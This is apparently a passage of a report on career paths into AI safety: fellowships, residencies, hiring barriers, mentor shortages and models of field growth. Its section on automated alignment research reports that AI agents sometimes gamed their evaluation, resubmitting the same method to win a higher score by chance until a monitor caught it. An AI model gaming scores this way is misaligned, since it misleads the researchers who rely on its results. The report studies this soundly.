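The workshop paid for participants' travel, meals and accommodation. The announcement quotes people who had attended earlier short events to show that such events can change careers. Ryan Kidd said that the Icecone event brought him from Australia and connected him with funders and experts, which helped him expand MATS. Brinton himself estimated that a student retreat got him involved three months sooner. These testimonials come from people who were early in their careers and stayed in the field, so they are weak evidence of how a weekend would affect a hospital administrator or a lawyer with 20 years of experience.

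More than 700 people applied, and although the organisers expanded the workshop, they still rejected most of them. Brinton wrote that most of the weaker applications came from people who had not absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. They advised applicants to look at neglected future risks, because companies and governments usually put more effort into current ones. They also valued evidence of commitment, such as starting a reading group or taking time off work to study.

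The workshop was therefore meant to help outsiders understand the field, but it mostly selected people who already understood it. Three days is too short to teach everything, and the organisers had far more applicants than places, so they had good reason to choose people who were almost ready. But this leaves out people who are further from ready. A cybersecurity manager who is worried about today's AI systems may need a few long conversations before she can explain why other risks might matter more. Brinton thought people could learn this without spending too much time, though usually by piecing it together from many sources.

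Language and background can make it harder to enter the field. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* describes entering after 15 years of editorial work in Russian-language media. The writer said the existing programmes were not exactly closed to them but seemed "designed around a different person", who was young, academic and English-speaking.

### Paid placements for senior people

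Anthropic (2026) offered a much more expensive route into the field. The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to work full-time on making AI safe and beneficial. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning, and they can ask for a placement of six weeks, three months or six months. Each resident gets an Anthropic mentor, a computing budget and time to study. The company prefers residents to work from San Francisco but allows some remote placements, especially short ones. Applications for the current round close on 22 November 2026.

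The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for a six-week placement. Anthropic aims for every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterwards, at the company or elsewhere.

Anthropic wants senior people because it believes that, as AI models become more capable, research depends increasingly on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often already do this well. In 2024, by contrast, AI companies had told MATS that they mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly. Anthropic still had to show that good judgement in a field such as physics carries over to AI safety. It points out that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists, but most of them have had years to learn the new subject. Residents also choose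 from problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so someone who stays for only six weeks will have few chances to show that they can set their own agenda.

According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), the MATS Residency lasts six to 24 months and lets up to 30 people a year pursue their own research. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for experienced academics and industry researchers from neighbouring fields who need time to build a record in AI safety. Another helps residents start an organisation.

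M3 is for people in computer security, who can protect AI models from theft or sabotage. M3's founder, Fernando Smith, was building it during the Generator Residency as a platform that matched people without mentors. By November 2026, Larkin listed it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. An experienced security engineer may need less supervision than a new researcher, which would help M3 avoid the usual shortage of mentors. An earlier programme kept the advisers but required less time. Effective Altruism's *AI Security Fellowship* describes four months of part-time remote work for experienced cybersecurity professionals, with expert guidance on each project.

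### What stops people who want to come

Thirteen of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who averaged 15 years of experience, called entering the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and unpaid projects on top of full-time work. The interviewers found most of the professionals through readers of an earlier article, so people frustrated by the process may have been more likely to come forward.

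Pay is part of the problem, though much less so for the few people who get the best-paid places:

| Programme | Length | Pay at a yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS founding track | 10 weeks | $60,000, plus housing and meals |
| Generator Residency | 3 months | $72,000, plus housing |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | About $101,000 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 |
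| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 |

Even a generous stipend ends when the placement does, so a professional with a mortgage has to consider the months without income that may follow as well as the monthly rate. BlueDot and others offer grants for career changes, but one person who had successfully moved into the field called them hard to understand from outside.

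Candidates spend a lot of unpaid time on hiring processes. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. They would have expected fewer stages for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of forms and tests, then met a final interviewer who had not seen that work. Some tests required several days in person, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't take leave.

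Employers have a reason to be selective. One vacancy for a special projects role drew 670 applications, which would take 56 hours to review at five minutes each, or under six hours at 30 seconds each. An interviewee said that some recruiters do spend only 30 seconds on a CV. At that speed, a recruiter will look for familiar names and programmes. Applicants have also begun to use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the advertisement that some can't discuss the listed experience on a call.

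The same shortcuts disadvantage outsiders. Five of the interviewees involved in hiring said that questions meant to test candidates' values instead tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and which vocabulary they used. Three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from other fields. A commenter who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were "too rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information.

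Some organisations also combine several unfinished tasks into one vacancy and give it a title that nobody uses elsewhere, so a specialist may not recognise a job she could do. If she does apply, the interviewer may have much less experience in her profession than she has. One person with about 15 years in senior digital product jobs found that organisations could not think of any use for those skills.

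If employers all look for the same signals, someone who fails to get one job will probably fail to get the others. The announcement of the Lateral Workshop lists this as one of the financial risks of changing career. Suppose a professional applies for ten jobs and has a 10% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, her chance of at least one offer is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Now suppose all ten employers want the same signs of familiarity with the field. She has a one in four chance of showing them, and if she does, she has a 40% chance at each job. Her chance of getting any particular job is still 10%, but her chance of at least one offer falls to:

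0.25 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 25%

More applications would hardly help a candidate. Feedback might, because it could show her what was missing, but many candidates learned little or nothing about why an employer had rejected them. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to continue.

Readers of the article suggested that employers could agree on job titles and the skills each job requires, recruit together, or keep a shared list of candidates who had already passed a test. One interviewee recommended the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the US government as a model. Applicants with any kind of graduate degree took a single national assessment, and those who passed could work for any federal agency that wanted them, with two paid years to see whether the job suited them. A shared test in AI safety would spare candidates from proving the same skill to many separate employers, but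 each employer would have to trust a test it did not control.

### The price of moving quickly

A short programme gives newcomers less time to learn how people in the field reason. BlueDot's *Context Week* describes how the organisation tried to speed up this learning with a four-day residential experiment in late summer 2026. The 24 participants, some new to AI safety and some already working in it, read primary sources, compared strategies and debated assigned positions. They also drafted career plans and got feedback on them. A few intensive days can give someone the main arguments and some contacts, but little chance to make mistakes on a real project and learn from them.

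How much this matters depends on the job. Kairos and Constellation thought professional experience was usually enough for finance, law and human resources, but not for programme management, where a manager has to notice which opportunities are worth pursuing. An accountant can start useful work while still learning about AI safety, but someone who decides which researchers to fund needs that knowledge from the first week.

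Employers also have less time to find out whether a person is good at the work. One organisation told the interviewers that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Without the trial, the organisation would probably have hired the wrong person. Hiring the wrong leader can do far more damage than hiring the wrong junior researcher.

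One commenter, who had worked in finance and other regulated professions, said that employers there accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a post empty. Which risk is greater depends partly on how much time is left. In a hypothetical example, a fast process takes one month and picks a good manager 70% of the time, while a slow one takes eight months and does so 90% of the time. A good manager produces one unit of value a month. A bad one produces no value and does h units of harm in total, and the organisation never finds a replacement.

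| Months until the work stops mattering | Fast process | Slow process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.7 × 23 − 0.3h = 16.1 − 0.3h | 0.9 × 16 − 0.1h = 14.4 − 0.1h |
| 48 | 0.7 × 47 − 0.3h = 32.9 − 0.3h | 0.9 × 40 − 0.1h = 36 − 0.1h |

With two years left, the fast process is better unless a bad manager does more harm than a good one does good in eight and a half months. With four years left, the slow process is better even if a bad manager does no harm. In both cases, an employer who can quickly notice and replace a bad manager has more reason to hire fast.

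A paid placement is a compromise, since the candidate earns a salary while the employer watches them work, but it has to last long enough for the employer to judge that work. Open Philanthropy's trials of research analysts needed about two months, longer than the shortest placement Anthropic now offers.

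## Mentors, vetting and jobs as limits on growth, 2024 to 2026

People on paid placements need supervisors, and jobs afterwards. As fellowships multiplied, it became less clear that AI safety had enough of either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, compiled in April 2026, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026, and that many programmes still take fewer people than they have room for. The claims about acceptance rates and unfilled places come from the writer's own then-unpublished research, and the post gives no method for its estimate of the number of fellows.

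### Fellows and jobs

Some programmes could plausibly accept under 3% of applicants, but MATS, the best-known, accepts more. In summer 2026 it offered places to 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or 5.7% (MATS, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by staff at another fellowship, puts that fellowship's rate at about 3.5% and describes rates under 5% as very common.

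Low acceptance rates also understate the share of applicants who get a place somewhere, because many people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 15% of the people get a place if nobody takes two.

The number of fellows is harder to check. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people would fill 17 to 21 cohorts the size of MATS's summer cohort, and MATS runs only three cohorts a year. The total therefore probably includes many people on part-time or remote programmes such as SPAR, and it may include some people twice, such as those who did SPAR in spring and MATS in summer.

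Stephen McAleese published an estimate in September 2025 that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with 620 at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations in policy, advocacy and similar work. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He searched for organisations online, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

Readers thought McAleese had counted too few people in some places and too many in others. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the center had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had counted ten. The same reader said McAleese had missed Chinese research groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. Another worked at a Cambridge institute listed at 25 people and thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. BlueDot Impact's estimate from later that year was about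 2,000 people, nearly twice McAleese's.

Both estimates count people who already have jobs, but new fellows need open positions. McAleese's totals imply the field grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, while Ryan Kidd of MATS put the growth in researchers at 25%. The table applies these rates to both estimates, assuming 2,250 fellows.

| People in the field | Growth in a year | New jobs | Fellows per new job |
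| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100 | 25% | 275 | 8.2 |
| 1,100 | 40% | 440 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 2.8 |

Competition may be milder than this because employers also replace people who leave, and some fellows return to their degrees or live on research grants. But fellows also compete with applicants who never did a fellowship.

MATS's record of keeping about 80% of its alumni in the field almost certainly doesn't hold for all these programmes. If 80% of 2,250 fellows took full-time jobs in AI safety, 1,800 people would join in a single year, which would nearly double even BlueDot's estimate.

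*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, at least a few of which took fewer people than they could. These empty places suggest that a shortage of places cannot explain all the rejections. The paper suggests that the fellowships with empty places may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. Alternatively, the selectors may have failed to recognise suitable applicants.

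### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but that organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone did not solve this, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the mentoring gets worse.

The shortage makes employers very selective. An organisation with no supervision to spare can't train a recruit, so it looks for someone who can choose their own research direction and be useful immediately. It also tries to avoid weak recruits, who would take up the time of the same few senior people. Employers therefore give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to praise from a researcher whose standards they know, than to interviews, qualifications or even publications. This makes it hard for newcomers to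 get started, because they need supervised work to earn the reference that would get them supervised work.

Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had people who could supervise more staff, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring. AI companies also tended to use engineers they already employed, who knew the company's systems, to build safety methods into their products.

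John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. MATS also has an interest in the finding that employers rely on fellowships when deciding whom to hire. But the finding about supervision fits the demand for managers that MATS found in 2024.

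The interviewees suggested six remedies:

| Remedy | What it would involve | What it might relieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer evaluation | Watching candidates do realistic work for more than three months | The difficulty of judging candidates |
| Shorter work trials | Four-week trials meant only to help employers decide whom to hire | The difficulty of judging candidates |
| Standard testimonials | A structured assessment by each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence | The difficulty of judging candidates |
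| Practice with large codebases | Fellows work together on shared computing clusters and software like a company's | The need for supervision after hiring |
| Placements in policy | Fellows join real policy work in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks | The need for supervision after hiring |
| Broader strategic knowledge | Fellows study forecasting, the economics of computing and which research plans address which dangers | The need for supervision after hiring |

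The requests for longer and shorter trials are compatible because the two lengths test different things. Four weeks may be enough to learn whether someone can work in a particular team, but even three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can do well without close supervision. Some interviewees thought shorter trials would let employers screen four to five times as many people. Cutting trials from three months to four weeks would allow only about three times as many, so employers would also have to spend less time on each person.

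Testimonials probably take the least work of the six remedies, since the mentor already knows the fellow. But mentors usually want their fellows to find jobs, and if they call everyone excellent, employers will ignore the testimonials, as they already ignore most professors' references. None of the six remedies creates jobs or directly adds supervisors.

### Mentor time

Fellowships have found it easier to recruit mentors than the interviews might suggest. In winter 2024–25, prospective mentors asked MATS for nearly three times as many fellows as it could take. One reader of *MATS mentor selection*, who had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to mentor, was astonished that 87 had applied.

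Both findings can be true because a MATS mentor's commitment is small and ends after three months, whereas an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for as long as they stay. Not every volunteer is a good mentor either, and MATS accepted fewer than half of the 87 volunteers. The shortage seems to be of good supervisors who have time for permanent colleagues, and fellowships take up some of that time.

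Whether the shortage eases depends on how quickly fellows become mentors themselves. Suppose each mentor trains k fellows a year, a share s of those fellows become mentors d years later, and a share q of mentors leave each year. Then:

mentors next year = (1 − q) × mentors this year + s × k × mentors (d − 1) years ago

If the number of mentors eventually multiplies by a steady factor g each year, then:

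(g − 1 + q) × g^(d − 1) = s × k

In an invented example, a field has 100 mentors who each train two fellows a year. One in ten fellows becomes a mentor after four years, and one in ten mentors leaves each year. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Long-run growth in mentors per year | Years to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% | 11 |
| Fellows become mentors after two years | 8.4% | 9 |
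| Only 5% of mentors leave each year | 10.0% | 7 |
| Each mentor trains four fellows a year | 15.8% | 5 |
| 20% of fellows become mentors | 15.8% | 5 |
| Only 5% of fellows become mentors | 0% | Never |

The number of mentors grows only if s × k is greater than q, meaning that mentors produce new mentors faster than they leave. Shorter training speeds up growth but can't turn a decline into growth. Training four fellows instead of two helps only if the extra fellows learn as much. If fellows learn less and the share who become mentors falls from 10% to 5%, growth stays at 6.5%.

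BlueDot wanted the field to more than double every year, which fellowships would struggle to support. For the number of mentors to double annually with a four-year delay, s × k would have to be 8.8. If one in ten fellows became a mentor, each mentor would need to train 88 fellows a year. Experienced researchers from other fields could help much sooner if they were ready to mentor on arrival. Ten of them would raise first-year growth by ten percentage points, though another ten each year would matter less as the field grew.

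The example leaves out fellows who become useful researchers but never mentor anyone. A programme could therefore produce a lot of good research while doing little to relieve the shortage of mentors. Alumni surveys that cover only jobs and publications would not show this.

### The cost of judging candidates

MATS's application records are unusually good evidence about vetting, the other shortage that effective altruists had blamed since 2019. In summer 2026, 804 people reached the stage where mentors read applications, although MATS's outline of the process gives about 600. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 of those got offers while the other 63 went on a waiting list.

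More than 2,000 people received no offer, and mentors had ranked only 63 of them. If the mentors ranked everyone they would have been happy to take, more places would have helped few people. But a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten, so far more than 63 of the people without offers could have been good applicants.

MATS (2026) also compared its central review scores with mentors' choices. In pairs with one applicant ranked by at least one mentor and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among applicants who had reached the mentors, the figure fell to 68%. The scores were thus much more useful for screening out weak applicants than for choosing between strong ones.

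Predicting who will do good work is harder. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, although the accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25%. A coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how well mentors thought fellows did there.

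These results are rough. Each cohort in the comparison had only 55 to 67 fellows, and an analysis of several features tends to look more accurate than it is with groups that small. MATS could compare only admitted fellows, who were more alike than its applicants as a whole, so the coding test may be more useful for screening out weak applicants than the result suggests. Mentors also tended to rate a fellow high or low on everything, so their ratings may reflect a general impression more than specific abilities. MATS concluded that it could identify people unlikely to succeed but that ranking those in the top fifth was largely guesswork.

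Applicants pay much of the cost of this process. One recorded 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025): four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors and five on tests. Suppose the summer 2026 applicants took as long at each stage, with all 2,203 completing the form, 804 answering mentors' questions and the 519 whom mentors took further doing the tests:

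(2,203 × 4) + (804 × 13) + (519 × 5) = 21,859 hours

That is about 173 hours for each offer, or more than a third of the 480 hours a fellow works in a 12-week programme. The estimate is weak because it relies on one person's times, and applicants can reuse some of their answers elsewhere. Still, a longer, better test could easily add more hours for applicants than it saved mentors.

### Jobs with money and a manager

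A funded job is little use to a beginner without a manager, and managers can offer jobs only if they are allowed to hire. Organisations can also lack other staff they need to grow. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that heads of operations and chiefs of staff were particularly hard to find. Employers wanted people who were both experienced and committed to AI safety, but mostly met committed juniors or experienced people who lacked that commitment. One good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers.

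Some of these shortages are hard to see from outside. When an organisation can't find a new leader, a researcher may take over out of duty, which fills the vacancy but removes someone from research. The post says it found no systematic evidence of a shortage of leaders or founders, only anecdotes and inference from how scarce senior people are.

The supply of funded jobs also depends on grantmakers. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He said they often missed promising opportunities for lack of time. Toon Alfrink made the same complaint about effective altruism in 2019. Some grantmaking teams have grown quickly, though. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI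 safety team tripled.

More grantmakers would help an organisation that has supervisors but no money more than one that has money but nobody to supervise a new recruit. A funder could tell the two apart by offering an organisation enough money for two more junior staff and asking who would manage them. If their manager would be a researcher who already manages six people, the grant might do more good by paying for another manager first.

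### When AI does the research

The shortage of supervisors would matter less if AI systems could do the work that newcomers now do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to make language models safer. The study came from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and the agents ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8.

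Each team of five agents worked on one of ten problems, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it and received a score, which it used to choose its next attempt. A team could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

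The human comparison group was 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem, and together they covered seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, which the agents overtook after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding the computing used to train the small models, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

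The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans got one attempt and no feedback. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also suggested that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine. It reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the human figure is an average across proposals, and the agents' best method scored only 20% better than the best human one.

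The study also covers only problems that researchers can already measure with a benchmark or an automated test. Its findings may not apply to open-ended research, where nobody knows how to tell whether an answer is right. People chose the problems and set the rules for the agents. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

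Even so, the agents did much of the quick experimental work that MATS expects of iterators. In the late-2025 interviews, employers still wanted iterators most, but they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who could create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that newcomers could simply switch to supplying ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that an experienced researcher's starting idea adds little on problems with a clear score, though it doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since the agents had read the same literature in both cases. Deciding what to measure may still be valuable,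 but few beginners can do it well.

AI can also raise the standard for the junior jobs that remain. Engineers at AI companies told MATS that experienced colleagues could spot and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while junior engineers often accepted it and someone later had to rewrite it. Employers that once needed junior engineers to write code may now need them to find faults in code that looks finished, a skill newcomers used to develop partly by writing code themselves.

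AI might instead help mentors train more people. If it answered newcomers' routine questions well enough for each mentor to take four fellows instead of two, the number of mentors in the invented example would grow by 15.8% a year instead of 6.5%. But mentors could also use the time to direct AI agents. If that lowered the average to 0.8 fellows a year per mentor, research output might rise immediately, but the number of mentors would eventually shrink by about 1.6% a year.

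Someone who expects AI to do senior researchers' work within four years has little reason to worry about that decline, because a fellow who starts today would not become a mentor before then. But if AI remains good at measurable problems and poor at the rest, the field will need experienced people for the harder work and will have trained too few of them.

### Does rejection waste people?

Selective programmes can raise the average quality of their fellows and still reject most of the best applicants. Suppose that applicants' ability follows a bell curve, that a programme admits the 5% with the highest application scores, and that the correlation between scores and ability is 0.5. That correlation is close to what MATS's most recent comparison of applications and ratings implies, though the true figure for all applicants could be higher or lower.

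| Share of applicants admitted | Average fellow's ability, compared with applicants | Share of the truly best 5% admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 85th percentile | 24% |
| 10% | 81st percentile | 39% |

When a programme accepts 5% of applicants, its average fellow is much better than the average applicant, but it rejects about three-quarters of the best 5%. If it doubles its intake, it accepts many more of them and average quality falls only slightly. But it also needs twice as much mentor time, and most of the extra fellows are not among the best 5%. The case for a larger intake is therefore strongest where places are unfilled and mentors have spare time.

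MATS has become more selective, but mentors' average ratings of its fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026. MATS took this as a sign that it was limited more by the quality of its applicants than by how it chose among them. However, mentors may compare fellows with their current peers, in which case a better cohort would get the same average.

Rejection also wastes more talent if applicants give up on the field than if they improve and get in a year later. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that almost all told people to reapply. That is poor advice for someone who applied to the wrong kind of programme. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which many applicants to advanced fellowships will have already tried.

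A few organisations did more. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, had seven versions of its letter and invited overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon offered the strongest applicants it rejected from its Career Accelerator a free trip to a workshop in Washington and put them on lists of promising candidates.

Programmes could also refer strong applicants directly to one another when they had no room for them. The post's writer doubted that programmes would trust one another's judgement enough or have time to make the referrals. Some of that distrust is justified, since MATS's scores were a poor guide to who would do well. But a programme with empty places would risk little by interviewing the 63 people on MATS's waiting list, because at least one mentor had thought each of them worth ranking.
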